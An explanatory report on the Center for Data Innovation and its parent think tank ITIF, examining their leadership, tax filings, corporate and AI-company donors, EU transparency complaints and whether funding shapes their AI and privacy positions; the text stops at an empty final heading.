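# The Center for Data Innovation: its funding, its industry donors and the dispute over its independence

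## What is the Center for Data Innovation, and who runs it?

The Center for Data Innovation is a research group in Washington that works on public policy for data and artificial intelligence (AI). It is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a nonprofit think tank that Robert D. Atkinson founded in 2006. Corporations, charitable foundations and individuals fund ITIF, and executives who handle government affairs for large technology companies have long sat on its board. Critics therefore say the Center speaks for industry in debates on AI and privacy, a charge ITIF rejects.

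The Center writes mainly for legislators and regulators. On its website it publishes reports, commentary, interviews, press releases, a weekly newsletter and "filings", which are submissions to public bodies, such as a March 2026 letter opposing a Maryland Senate bill. It also holds events. ITIF's *Center for Data Innovation* names Google as the sponsor of a January 2026 event ahead of an international AI summit in New Delhi.

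The Center wants governments to target specific AI risks and otherwise leave AI development alone. Posts from September 2026, which ITIF's *Data Innovation* summarises, support more testing, monitoring and security research but oppose a slowdown and a government-mandated "kill switch" for AI systems. The Center takes a similar position on privacy law. In a March 2026 report, its founder, Daniel Castro, asked lawmakers to regulate what AI systems produce and not the public data that developers train them on.

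Castro probably set up the Center between 2012 and 2015. ITIF's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for the year to February 2012 still lists him as a senior analyst and does not include the Center in its description of ITIF's activities. By December 2015 the Center was publishing under its own name.

### The Center's place inside ITIF

ITIF describes itself as having seven policy centers but lists eight, with the Center first. The others deal with clean energy, competition policy, life sciences, industrial strategy, foreign measures against US technology companies, Canada and South Korea. ITIF calls only the Canadian center, based in Ottawa, an "affiliate".

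Tax records should show whether the Center is a legal entity separate from ITIF. ITIF has 501(c)(3) status, the US tax status for charities and educational bodies, which limits how much it may lobby and does not require it to name its donors publicly. US law requires ITIF to file a Form 990 each year, listing its income, spending, board members and top salaries, and to let the public inspect it.

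In its return for the year to February 2022, which it later amended, ITIF treats the Center as part of itself. According to Siviq's *Information Technology and Innovation Foundation*, a web copy of the filing, ITIF itself employed Castro as vice president for the Center and paid him $847,288 in salary and other compensation. The return has one set of accounts for the whole organisation. ITIF also reported that it had no "disregarded entity", a wholly owned company that the tax authorities treat as part of its parent. That does not by itself rule out a separately incorporated affiliate, but an older ITIF staff list also includes the Center's analysts as ITIF employees, and none of these records shows a separate board or budget. The Center is very likely a department of ITIF with its own name and website. If so, a gift for the Center's work is legally a gift to ITIF, and the only directors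 responsible for the Center are ITIF's.

ITIF reported no lobbying in either the year to February 2012 or the year to February 2022. US tax law defines lobbying narrowly, and nonpartisan analysis of a bill can fall outside the definition, so ITIF could have done a good deal to try to change policy and still reported none. In the later year, it had one employee in Europe and spent $74,527 there on what it described in its return as research, analysis and advocacy. The relevant public record for such work is the EU Transparency Register, where organisations that seek to influence EU law and policy declare who they are and what interests they pursue.

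### The founding, and what ITI had to do with it

Atkinson came to ITIF from the Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist Democratic think tank, where he was a vice president. ITIF's first board co-chairs were two former members of Congress, Republican Jennifer Dunn and Democrat Calvin Dooley. In its own accounts, ITIF credits Atkinson with the founding and does not mention the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association of technology companies.

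In its tax return for the year to February 2012, ITIF listed $95,806 for "ITI overhead", just under 4 percent of its spending that year. Overhead normally means shared running costs such as administration, and ITIF listed the cost of its premises separately, at $225,139. ITI's chief executive, Dean Garfield, sat on ITIF's board, as did Christopher Caine, whose consulting company had ITI as a client. ITIF disclosed Caine's connection to ITI in a note to the return.

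This is good evidence that ITIF and the trade association worked closely together in ITIF's sixth year, but much weaker evidence about 2006. The return doesn't show who first funded ITIF or whose idea it was. It gives only totals for the early years, with contributions rising from $748,000 in the year that began in 2007 to more than $3.3 million by 2011. Help from a trade association would have mattered most when ITIF was small, and the return gives no names for that period.

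Some answers on the form also count against the idea that ITI controlled ITIF. ITIF stated that no outside person or body could appoint its directors or veto their decisions, and that it was not "related" to any other organisation. In tax terms, this chiefly means that neither organisation controls the other. A trade association can still have influence without such powers, through a seat on the board or a shared office. On this record, ITI was a close associate of ITIF by 2011, but the claim that it created ITIF remains unproven.

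### From Atkinson to Castro

Atkinson led ITIF for two decades and retired at the end of April 2026. Castro took over on 4 May. He had joined ITIF in 2007, a year after it was founded, and had long been both a vice president and director of the Center. When ITIF announced the succession, it said the board had chosen him unanimously, and Atkinson credited him with work on strategy and operations across ITIF as well as with building up the Center.

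It is less clear who directs the Center now. In its statement on the day Castro took office, ITIF described the directorship as a post he had previously held and named no successor. His biography on ITIF's website, *Daniel Castro*, still called him the Center's director that month. By late November 2026, ITIF listed three people under the Center: Castro, as president of ITIF; David Kertai, a research assistant; and Michelle Lopes Maldonado, associate director of AI policy. None was listed as the Center's director.

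Maldonado is the most senior of the three people whose posts are in the Center. ITIF hired her in June, a month after she left the Virginia House of Delegates, where she had served three terms and founded a technology caucus (ITIF, 2026). Before politics, she was senior counsel and business development director at AOL. Hodan Omaar, who wrote several of the Center's pieces on AI legislation in early 2026, has left. ITIF's *Hodan Omaar* lists her as a former senior policy manager.

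Castro most likely still oversees the Center as ITIF's president, with Maldonado leading its AI work day to day. ITIF may also have left the director's post open while it looks for someone. Either way, the person with the most authority over the Center's work is now also responsible for ITIF's finances, which he was not when he was the Center's director.

### The board, and what "independent" means

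Two former members of Congress co-chair ITIF's board. Philip English, a Pennsylvania Republican, is a senior government relations adviser at the law firm Arent Fox and co-chairs its government relations practice, according to ITIF's *Philip English*. Ron Kind, a Democrat who spent 26 years in the House, replaced Susan Davis as co-chair in 2023. He was then senior counsel in the legislative and public policy practice at the law firm Arnold & Porter (ITIF, 2023).

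At least one current director, Shannon Kellogg, works on policy for a large technology company. He is a vice president of public policy at Amazon, responsible for its cloud business's policy work across the Americas. ITIF's *Shannon Kellogg* lists AI, data protection and data centers among his team's subjects, and the Center publishes recommendations on all three. He is also vice chairman of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group.

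Kellogg was already a director in 2021, when the board also included people from Microsoft, Google, Facebook, Oracle and Qualcomm. The return for the year to February 2022 lists all 26 voting members but not their employers. They include Fred Humphries, who ran US government affairs for Microsoft; Jason Mahler, who did similar work for Oracle; and Jason Oxman, who had followed Garfield as head of ITI. Counting Oxman and one person from each of the six companies, at least seven of the 26 came from large technology companies or their trade association.

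The other directors had more varied backgrounds. Several came from universities and research institutes, including William Bonvillian, who had run the Washington office of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Blair Levin of the Brookings Institution. David Goldston had run government affairs at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. Turnover was slow. Of the 25 directors other than Atkinson, 11 had been on the board ten years earlier. All 25 were unpaid, and ITIF said they spent an average of one hour a week on board work, which is enough time to choose a president and approve his salary but hardly enough to supervise individual reports.

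On the same return, ITIF counted 25 of its 26 voting members as independent. On the tax form, the word refers to a director's financial dealings with the nonprofit, not ties to the industry. Under the Internal Revenue Service's instructions for Form 990, a director is independent if neither the nonprofit nor a related organisation pays them as an employee, pays them more than $10,000 in the year as a contractor, or has business dealings with them or their family that the form requires it to report. Reasonable fees for serving on the board do not count. A director can also donate any amount to the nonprofit and still be independent.

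An employee of a company that gives money to ITIF can pass every one of these tests. The company pays both the salary and the gift, whereas the tests cover payments from ITIF. The rule makes sense for its purpose, which is to show whether insiders might enrich themselves at a charity's expense. Atkinson, as the salaried president, was almost certainly the one member who failed. Ten years earlier, ITIF also counted all but one of its voting members as independent, 21 of 22. Garfield was very probably one of the 21, although his trade association was named among ITIF's costs.

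The figure of 25 out of 26 is therefore a poor measure of distance from the technology industry. If ITIF had also left out the directors who worked for technology companies or for ITI, the number would have been at most 18.

ITIF's own rules govern conflicts of interest that fall outside the tax definition. In its return for the year to February 2012, ITIF answered no when asked if it had a written conflict-of-interest policy, yet a note in the same return mentions a policy that directors receive every year. By the year to February 2022, it answered yes. According to ITIF's explanation, which Siviq reproduces, directors, officers and key employees get a copy every year with a reminder to report any conflict. The explanation does not cover whether a director must stand aside when the Center takes a position on a law that affects his or her employer.

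## Who pays for ITIF and the Center, and how much?

Companies and trade associations make up 55 of the 61 donors on ITIF's supporters list of July 2026. ITIF received $5.25 million of its $5.8 million income from gifts in the year to February 2025, the latest year for which Civic Intelligence has a tax return. ITIF does not publish what each donor gave, so outsiders know the total and most of the names but can only estimate the limits within which any one gift falls.

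### Income and spending

ITIF's financial year ends in February, and the table labels each year by its end date. The totals come from another page on the Siviq website, Civic Intelligence's *Information Technology and Innovation*, which copies them from ITIF's tax returns. The 2018 totals match those in ITIF's *Form 990*.

| Year to February | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $3.67 million | $3.20 million |
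| 2016 | $3.42 million | $3.34 million |
| 2018 | $3.74 million | $3.90 million |
| 2020 | $4.94 million | $4.58 million |
| 2021 | $6.40 million | $4.58 million |
| 2022 | $8.25 million | $5.26 million |
| 2023 | $7.57 million | $7.49 million |
| 2024 | $6.65 million | $6.76 million |
| 2025 | $5.80 million | $6.93 million |

ITIF's income barely changed between 2014 and 2018, then more than doubled by 2022. It has since fallen by 30 percent while spending has risen by about as much, and in 2025 ITIF spent $1.12 million more than it took in.

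The 2022 peak of $8.25 million comes from an amended return that ITIF signed in January 2024, 13 months after the original. The original return, which Civic Intelligence also reproduces, put that year's income at $7.01 million. On that figure, income would have peaked a year later, at $7.57 million. ITIF said it had raised its figures for contributions and programme income and lowered its total expenses, but did not explain why the first figures were wrong. ITIF also began 2022 with $3.3 million of deferred revenue, money it had received or billed for later periods, and ended it with $2.4 million, so roughly $900,000 of that year's income came from earlier fundraising.

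Nearly all of ITIF's income comes from donations, which were $8.11 million, or 98 percent of the total, in its amended 2022 return. By 2025 donations had fallen by more than a third. Their share of income had fallen to 90 percent, partly because ITIF's investment income had risen from $136,335 to $456,561 over the same three years.

ITIF's net assets (what it owns minus what it owes) were $8.6 million in February 2025, about 15 months of spending. It could therefore lose a large donor without closing or even shrinking at once. That makes crude financial pressure from any single company less plausible, but ITIF still has good reason to keep its donors because its income has fallen for three years.

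Most of the spending goes on people, who accounted for $4.78 million, or 69 percent, in 2025. Castro's pay that year was $341,577. His pay in the 2022 return was unusually high, at $847,288, and probably included deferred pay that ITIF had set aside over several years. In its 2018 return, ITIF reported putting $35,000 into a deferred-pay plan for him. Work in Europe cost $183,735 in 2025, more than twice the 2022 figure.

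ITIF's own staff now raise its money, at a cost of $397,009 in 2025. In its return for the year to February 2012, ITIF credited an outside professional fundraiser, Helen Milby, with bringing in $1,987,500, or 59 percent of that year's contributions.

### The supporters list

ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists donors who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year but omits the amounts. On 31 July 2026 it had 61 entries: 46 companies and nine trade associations from a wide range of industries, plus five foundations and one anonymous donor.

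| Industry | Companies | Trade associations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, internet, AI and computing equipment | 13 | 2 | 15 |
| Drugs and medical tests | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| Computer chips | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Telecoms and cable | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Transport and aerospace | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Media and entertainment | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Retail, payments and mailing | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Some companies could belong in more than one row. Amazon, for example, is both a retailer and a cloud company, and SpaceX sells internet access as well as rocket launches.

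The large AI and data companies on the list are Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA. The list also includes Adobe, Cisco, Intel, Qualcomm, the robot maker Boston Dynamics and the quantum computing company D-Wave. Anthropic is the only donor whose main business is developing AI models. OpenAI is not listed. It may have given nothing, or $10,000 or less, and it could in principle be the anonymous donor.

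Computing and chip companies and their associations account for 23 of the 61 entries, and telecoms donors, including AT&T, Comcast, T-Mobile and Verizon, bring the total to 30, almost half. Eleven drug companies also gave, among them Amgen, Eli Lilly, Merck, Novartis and Pfizer, as did their US trade association, PhRMA. ITIF has a separate center for life sciences policy, which is a more obvious reason for their support than anything the Center publishes on AI. Other donors include Disney and Universal Music in media, and Boeing, Uber and the Norfolk Southern railway in transport.

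Some of the 61 entries on the list are connected. Comcast owns NBCUniversal, and both are listed. Some listed companies also pay dues to listed trade associations. Amazon and Facebook were members of ITI (listed as ITIC) in 2017, so they could support ITIF both directly and through their ITI dues.

Five of the six technology companies with people on ITIF's board in 2021 were donors in 2026: Amazon, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Google (through Alphabet) and Facebook (now Meta). The sixth, Oracle, was not. ITI, whose chief executive was also on the board, was a donor too.

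### Grants from trade associations

Better figures exist for trade associations, because they are nonprofits and report their grants on their own tax returns. In 2017 the technology news site Gizmodo used such forms to add up what four of them had given ITIF in the tax years 2011 to 2014:

- CTIA, which represents the wireless industry: $235,000
- NCTA, which represents cable companies: $220,000
- ITI: $199,015
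- the Motion Picture Association of America: $174,000

Together the four associations gave $828,015, or about $207,000 a year. ITIF was then receiving roughly $3.5 million a year in contributions, so the four supplied around 6 percent, and none supplied much more than 1.5 percent. The total is a minimum for industry money because it leaves out everything that companies gave directly. Google, for instance, listed ITIF among the organisations it had supported but did not disclose an amount that Gizmodo could add.

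All four associations were still on the supporters list in 2026. The New York Times had named Cisco and IBM as donors in 2007, and of those two, only Cisco was on the 2026 list.

ITI has given ITIF grants, and ITIF also pays ITI. ITIF reported "ITI overhead" of $95,806 in the year to February 2012, and the figure had risen to $148,133 by 2018. For 2025 ITIF reported paying ITI $132,000 for "HR & shared space services", which is very likely what "ITI overhead" covered. ITI's grants averaged about $50,000 a year between 2011 and 2014, so ITIF may well have paid ITI more than it received. Either way, ITI was not one of ITIF's main sources of money in those years.

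### Foundations and government

Foundations now provide a small share of ITIF's funding. The five on the 2026 list are the George W. Bauer, Bockus Brown and Winkler family foundations, the Nichols Foundation and the Smith Richardson Foundation. Their grants are probably similar in scale to one from November 2020, when the Hewlett Foundation awarded ITIF $100,000 over two years for general support, including a plan to hire a fellow for its cybersecurity and technology policy team. That grant averaged $50,000 a year, less than 1 percent of ITIF's income at the time.

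ITIF used to get more of its income from government. In the year to February 2012 it received $264,014 in government grants, about 8 percent of its income. It spent $359,339 that year under a grant from the Election Assistance Commission, a federal agency, for research on making voting easier for injured members of the armed forces. ITIF reported no government grants in its returns for 2018, 2022, 2024 or 2025.

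### How large could a single gift be?

A spokesperson told Gizmodo in 2017 that no supporter accounted for "more than a single-digit share of our budget".

If each of the 61 listed donors gave $10,000, their gifts would total $610,000, about a tenth of ITIF's income in 2025. That would leave $4.6 million of contributions unexplained, and small donors are unlikely to have given the rest. The comparison is approximate because the 2026 list probably covers the following financial year. If the listed donors gave all of ITIF's contributions, the average gift was about $86,000. The true average is probably closer to that than to $10,000, since the four trade associations were averaging about $52,000 a year when ITIF's contributions were a third lower.

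Some gifts could still be far larger than the average. Nine percent of ITIF's 2025 income is $522,000, so a donor could give more than half a million dollars without breaking the 2017 limit, and the list would show its name in the same way as that of a company that gave $11,000. The limit applies to each donor separately. If Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA had each given just over $10,000, they would together have supplied a little over 1 percent of ITIF's income, compared with 63 percent if each had given 9 percent. The public figures are consistent with both extremes, though neither is likely.

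ITIF's tax returns narrow the range a little, at least for earlier years. To keep its status as a publicly supported charity, ITIF must show that it does not depend on a handful of donors. It adds up five years of support and reports how much its larger donors gave above a threshold of 2 percent of that total. Government bodies and other publicly supported charities do not count as donors for this purpose.

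ITIF received $17.6 million in contributions in the five years to February 2018. The threshold was about $358,000 per donor over that period, or $72,000 a year, and the amounts donors gave beyond it totaled $1.82 million. If all of that excess came from one donor, that donor would have given $2.18 million, or 12 percent of contributions, which would be hard to reconcile with the 2017 statement. Two equal donors would have given about $1.27 million each, or 7 percent of contributions each. Ten equal donors would have given $540,000 each, or 31 percent of contributions in total.

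If the statement was accurate, ITIF had at least two donors, and possibly many more, who gave well over $72,000 a year on average. The return does not give their number or names. ITIF appears to have been growing less dependent on its biggest donors, because the excess was 10 percent of contributions in this period, down from 18 percent in the five years to February 2012. The total income figures do not show whether that continued as income rose and fell after 2018.

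### The Center's share of the money

No public source separates the Center's money from ITIF's. ITIF put all its programme work, $3,425,884, on a single line of its 2018 return, and its supporters list covers ITIF as a whole. These records therefore don't show whether a drug company's gift paid for work on medicines or a cloud company's gift paid for work on AI. Google's sponsorship of the Center's January 2026 event is a rare visible link between a donor's money and the Center.

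The Center's cost is easier to estimate than its funding. ITIF spent about $147,000 per employee in 2025. At that rate, a team of three would cost around $440,000 a year, or 6 percent of ITIF's spending. The true figure could be much higher, since Castro earns far more than the average and the Center has had other staff. But if the estimate is roughly right, one gift within the single-digit limit could have covered the Center's whole budget.

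## Does ITIF disclose enough about its donors?

ITIF names its larger donors but does not disclose how much each one gave or what the money was for. This is still more than US law requires and more than many think tanks publish. Critics say ITIF released the names only after two European campaign groups publicly challenged the Center in 2020.

### The 2020 complaints in Brussels

The two groups were Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, and LobbyControl, a German nonprofit with similar aims. In September 2020 they compared what technology companies and think tanks had declared in the EU Transparency Register. Google's entry listed the Center among its memberships, but the Center's own entry named no members or funders, according to the groups' *Big Tech Lobbying*. The Center also did not mention any ties to technology companies in its position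 paper on the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms then in preparation.

The groups called this a clear violation of the register's code of conduct, which requires registrants to declare the interests or aims they promote and, where applicable, the clients or members they represent. Corporate Europe Observatory also filed complaints alleging that the Center and ITIF had hidden their relationship with large technology companies and those companies' lobby groups, which seemed to have helped set up, fund and oversee the think tank.

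The rule supports the charge less firmly than the groups suggested. It covers the people or companies an organisation represents, and a think tank can argue that it represents only itself. Google's declaration helps the critics, since an organisation with members would seem to have something to declare. But the register's guidelines, quoted in *Alerts to the EU Transparency Register Secretariat* (Bank, 2020), ask companies to list membership of associations, networks "or other bodies". Google may have listed any organisation it paid under that heading.

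Two months later, ALTER-EU, a coalition whose steering committee included people from both groups, wrote to the European Commission that the Center refused to name its funders, among them Google and Facebook. But *Privileged and unbalanced access by Big Tech lobby* (2020), as the letter was titled, also acknowledged that EU rules did not oblige think tanks to disclose their funding, and asked the Commission to close this "loophole". The Center was therefore probably within the rules when it left out its funders, and the complaint about members was stronger.

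The coalition also objected to Commission vice-president Margrethe Vestager's plan to attend a European AI policy conference that December. Agarwal (2020), an official replying on her behalf in *Privileged and unbalanced access by Big Tech lobby*, called the suggestions on think tanks interesting and referred them to the staff of the vice-president in charge of transparency, but did not mention the Center.

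There is no known ruling on the complaints against the Center and ITIF, and no known reply from either organization. A joint secretariat was responsible for checking compliance with the code. The European Parliament and European Commission's *Informe anual sobre el funcionamiento del Registro de transparencia 2020* covers the secretariat's work that year.

LobbyControl's own alerts to the secretariat concerned Facebook, Apple, Google, Amazon and an association of internet providers. *The Lobby Network* (Bank, Duffy and colleagues, 2021) reports that after these alerts, the four companies updated their entries and published ties to think tanks by August 2021. Amazon still did not list the Center, although ITIF named Amazon as a supporter.

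Bank and colleagues also write that the Center listed its funders only after the two groups had publicly questioned its ties, pointing to ITIF's supporters list. If they are right, the list first appeared between late November 2020, when the coalition was still complaining of a refusal, and August 2021. The critics are the only source for this dating, and they had some interest in taking credit for the list and could have missed an earlier version.

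It is unclear what the Center's and Google's register entries contain now. The best available evidence is LobbyControl's *lobby network top 20*, an undated list, compiled from the register, of the affiliations that 20 top companies had declared. It includes both the Center and ITIF, so at least one company had declared an affiliation with each. The list does not show which companies did so, or what the Center declares about itself.

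### Google's letter

In June 2020 LobbyControl asked Google about its ties to other organisations. Google's head of government affairs in Europe replied in *Your request for information* (2020) that the company had policies to protect the independence of those it sponsors, "including a requirement to disclose funding". The letter listed 18 memberships, all managed by Google's German team, and the Center was not among them.

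If the Center was subject to that requirement, it should have been disclosing Google's money before the complaints, but its critics say it was not. Google may have failed to enforce its policy, or it may have applied the policy to sponsored projects and events but not to memberships or general support. The letter does not specify where a recipient must disclose the funding, or to whom. The Center's public credit to Google for its January 2026 event would satisfy the policy under either reading.

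### What the ratings measure

At the top of its supporters list, ITIF cites a "seal of transparency" from Candid and three stars from Charity Navigator. Both organisations mainly serve people deciding whether to give to a charity, though readers could easily mistake the ratings for judgements of the list itself. Candid awards seals to nonprofits that fill in their profiles in its database, with higher levels for those that provide more information. ITIF does not say which level it earned.

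Charity Navigator's profile of ITIF draws on the tax return for fiscal 2025 and assesses financial controls. ITIF gets full marks for having an audit committee and a policy on keeping records, and for reporting no loans to its officers and no major diversion of assets. None of the items deals with who the donors are or whether they influence research.

Charity Navigator gave ITIF a zero for one item, which was whether it publishes its tax return on its website. This may be a paperwork error, since ITIF's supporters page has a heading for the returns and Charity Navigator relies on what a nonprofit reports in the return itself.

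### Names, amounts and purposes

The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that wants a less military US foreign policy, has devised a test for what these ratings leave out. Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money* awards up to five stars for answers to five questions. Applied to ITIF's list of July 2026, the test gives this result:

| Question | ITIF | Stars |
|---|---|---|
| Does it publish a list of donors? | Yes | 1 |
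| Is the list free of anonymous donors of $10,000 or more? | No, it has one | 0 |
| Does it update the list every year? | Probably | 1 |
| Does it give exact amounts (worth two stars)? | No | 0 |
| If not, does it sort donors into four or more ranges? | No | 0 |

The third answer is only probable, because it rests on ITIF's statement that the list covers "the past fiscal year". ITIF also scores two on an older scale. Transparify's *What is think tank transparency?* gives two stars to a think tank that names all or many of its donors but provides little or no financial information. To earn a third star, ITIF would have to group its donors into two or three broad bands by amount given.

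Two stars is an ordinary score. The Quincy Institute rated 50 prominent US think tanks and classed nine as fully transparent and 23 as partly transparent, while the other 18 revealed no donors. In a later count of 75 foreign policy think tanks, about 40 percent disclosed no donors, according to the institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026). The institute, which gave itself four stars, wants Congress to make nonprofits that seek to influence policy name their corporate and government donors above $10,000, a standard that ITIF's list already comes close to meeting.

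Some research bodies disclose much more than ITIF. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) sorts its donors into bands by amount and separately lists gifts for particular projects, naming each project. Google and Microsoft, which also fund ITIF, are both in NBER's top band for unrestricted gifts, $25,000 to $30,000. Microsoft also gave between $10,000 and $29,999 for work on digitization and AI. Both companies evidently accept that a recipient will publish roughly what they gave, so donor confidentiality is a weak reason for ITIF to withhold the same information. It would be a better reason if their gifts to ITIF were far larger, but the amounts would then matter most to readers.

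ITIF's list also omits the purpose of each donation, though donors occasionally publish it themselves. The Hewlett Foundation published the amount, term and purpose of its 2020 grant to ITIF, details that a list like ITIF's leaves out.

Anonymous gifts are common in the field, and only one of the 61 entries on ITIF's list is anonymous. NBER also lists one anonymous donor but gives the size of the gift as between $20,000 and $24,999, which limits how much influence it could have. The Quincy Institute found that the Brookings Institution, a much larger think tank, took just under $4 million from nine anonymous sources in 2023, but Brookings does not allow companies or governments to give anonymously. ITIF's supporters page contains no such rule, so its anonymous donor could be a technology company.

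### Notices in the Center's papers

Officials who receive a paper from the Center will see ITIF's donors only if they look up its list. In 2024 the Center for Data Innovation sent the EU's AI Office a ten-page submission on its planned code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models. Google, Meta and Microsoft develop such models, and ITIF listed all three as supporters in 2021 and 2026. The submission describes the Center as part of ITIF, "a nonprofit, nonpartisan think tank", and links to ITIF's website. It does not mention donors or give a Transparency Register number, though the Center may have supplied the number separately.

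This omission is probably the Center's normal practice, at least in Europe, because the critics also found it in the Center's Digital Services Act paper in 2020 and in its policy papers in 2021. The Center could fix this by adding one sentence with a link to the supporters list.

### The code of ethics

ITIF does not appear to have published its code of ethics, which it calls "internal". Its description of itself lists only the code's headings: analytical rigor, original thinking, policy pragmatism and editorial independence. ITIF's profile on the World Economic Forum website gives the last as "independence from external direction or bias". This is a more specific promise, because it would rule out taking instructions from donors. Neither wording shows whether ITIF has an editorial firewall, a rule that people who give or raise money have no say in what its analysts research or conclude.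 It is also unclear whether donors may see drafts.

Brookings publishes a summary of its rules, with links to its full policies on conflicts of interest. Its scholars have the final say over their methods and conclusions, and its staff may not promote a donor's interests or let any outside party try to predetermine a recommendation. Unlike four headings, a published rule gives a journalist or a disgruntled employee something definite to hold the institution to, though publishing it does not prove that anyone follows it.

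ITIF could not simply copy the Brookings policy, because Brookings takes no positions as an institution and ITIF does. ITIF states openly that it has "a considered faith in markets and businesses of all sizes" and that its goals and values determine which issues it takes up and how it analyses them. This is useful disclosure, because it tells readers ITIF's general outlook, which a donor list cannot do. But an institution that takes positions has more need of a public rule on who may shape them, because its analysts' freedom to disagree is less of a safeguard.

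### Two meanings of lobbying

ITIF reported no lobbying in its 2012 and 2022 tax returns. Those returns can be consistent with its description of its work as advising policymakers "through direct interaction at all levels of government" and its claim that its advocacy helped bring about several federal laws and programs.

For a 501(c)(3) body, lobbying means trying to influence legislation, such as by urging legislators or the public to oppose a bill. It does not include trying to shape agency regulations or giving testimony that a committee has requested in writing. Nonpartisan analysis is also exempt, even if it ends with a recommendation, provided it sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own view. Brookings relies on the same distinction. It forbids its scholars to lobby, but they testify before Congress and meet officials.

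The Center's March 2026 letter against a Maryland Senate bill is closer to lobbying. For tax purposes, a letter opposing a particular bill is lobbying unless an exception applies, and ITIF will have to decide how to classify the letter in its return for the year ending February 2027.

The EU register covers attempts to influence legislation, policy and how policy is implemented, and think tanks register alongside companies and trade associations. A submission to the AI Office clearly qualifies, although a similar submission to a US agency would not count as lobbying for tax purposes. An organisation can therefore belong on the EU register without having broken any American rule or misreported anything in its tax return.

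The register is a poor guide to how much a think tank spends on influencing the EU. Since September 2021 non-commercial organisations have had to report their total annual budget, while others report what they spend on lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl warn on LobbyFacts, a database they run, that this difference could cause confusion, and Integrity Watch EU's *Lobbyists* calls side-by-side comparisons misleading. If ITIF registered as a non-commercial body, its declared budget for the year to February 2025 would be nearly 38 times what it spent on work in Europe.

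## Do the Center's positions on AI and privacy follow its donors' interests?

The Center's positions on AI and privacy mostly suit its technology donors. The positions also follow from principles that ITIF states openly, so the match alone does not show that money shaped them. The Center's cost estimates and the disputes that divided its donors are better evidence.

### The critics' case

In a 2017 study of three decades of technology journalism, ITIF concluded that coverage had grown more pessimistic. It saw this as support for what it called a "privacy panic cycle", in which activists make ever more extreme claims because the media reward them. Gizmodo replied that ITIF took money from trade associations with a stake in the matter. It also pointed to other overlaps, such as ITIF's criticism of people campaigning for city-run broadband, which the cable association NCTA also opposed. The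 article's author conceded that "maybe that funding means nothing", and the article gave no evidence that a donor had asked for any of this work.

Max Moran of the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, made a similar case about a privacy bill in The American Prospect's *Moderate Democrats Back a Privacy Bill, Minus the Privacy* (2019). The bill's sponsor was Suzan DelBene, a Democratic congresswoman who had worked for Microsoft and was an honorary co-chair of ITIF's board. The bill would have overridden state privacy laws, including California's, which Moran considered much stronger. DelBene's press release quoted Castro in support, alongside a software trade association whose members included Apple and Microsoft. ITIF also announced its support in its own release, *DelBene Privacy Bill Would Protect Consumers Without Undermining Innovation* (2019).

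According to Moran, the bill also required companies to get users' opt-in consent. Just over four months after backing it, ITIF listed opt-in consent among the rules that make privacy laws expensive. ITIF was therefore willing to accept a rule it disliked, probably because it shared the technology industry's wish for one national law in place of many state ones.

The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy with ‘warnings’* (2021) called the Center's estimate of what the EU's AI Act would cost "fuzzy, cherry-picked math" and listed ITIF directors who worked for large technology companies. The estimate contained a large error, but the article did not identify any specific mistake.

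SOMO, a Dutch nonprofit that researches multinational companies, makes the most developed version of the charge. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*, written after November 2025, covers EU digital law and cites ITIF's criticism of the Digital Markets Act, which sets special rules for the largest online platforms. It also cites the Center's defence of targeted advertising and its AI Act estimate. SOMO accepts that each think tank may believe its own analysis, but argues that technology companies fund these think tanks because their analysis will mostly support the companies' positions.

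### ITIF's reply and what a firewall can do

ITIF's spokesperson told Gizmodo that the organisation works "much like a newsroom, where there are firewalls between advertising and editorial", and that contributors "have no say in our policy analysis or editorial process". ITIF told SOMO that the criticism was "reductive, intellectually insulting nonsense". It denied that technology companies' money had changed its conclusions, and said it had criticised such companies and backed reforms they disliked.

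Money could influence a think tank in at least four ways:

- instruction, where a donor tells analysts what to conclude
- self-censorship, where analysts avoid conclusions they expect a donor to dislike
- choice of topics, where funding determines which subjects get attention
- donor selection, where donors fund analysts who already agree with them

An editorial firewall directly prevents donors only from telling analysts what to write. Analysts can still censor themselves without speaking to a donor, and a firewall does not affect whom companies choose to fund. The comparison with a newsroom is also weak at the top of ITIF, because its president is responsible for both research and finances, while a newspaper with a proper firewall would keep its editor out of advertising sales.

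ITIF's answer to SOMO does not address donor selection either. Even if ITIF would have reached all its conclusions without corporate money, companies could still have paid for more of those conclusions to reach legislators, while groups with other views had less to spend.

### Evidence from other think tanks

In a 2025 study of how funding affects American think tanks, the Quincy Institute concluded that donors rarely pay for particular research and that subtler effects are much more common. One of the study's main sources is research by Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas on 45 think tanks that work on nuclear weapons policy. They interviewed dozens of current and former staff, as well as grant managers. One grant manager said that recipients know they may lose their funding if they are "very disloyal".

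At a panel recorded in the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding in America* (2025), Pelopidas said that he and Egeland had found direct censorship to be very rare but self-censorship widespread. They also found that donors' expectations led think tanks to hire people who already agreed with the donors. An analyst's sincerity is therefore a poor defence against the charge of donor influence, since the analyst may have been hired for holding those views.

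This evidence is only suggestive for ITIF. All 45 think tanks took money from nuclear contractors or interested governments, so the researchers had no unfunded group to compare them with. The Quincy Institute's data cover governments and military contractors, not technology companies, and the institute warns that its data do not imply causation.

ITIF's funding may also carry less risk than that of some other think tanks. Estefanía Terán Valdez, who presented a survey of 297 think tanks at the same panel, argued that the form of funding matters more than its source. Short-term project grants constrain research more than general support does, and relying on several donors reduces the influence of each. ITIF says no donor supplies as much as a tenth of its budget, which would limit each donor's influence, but it does not disclose how much of its money is for particular projects.

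### What ITIF's principles predict

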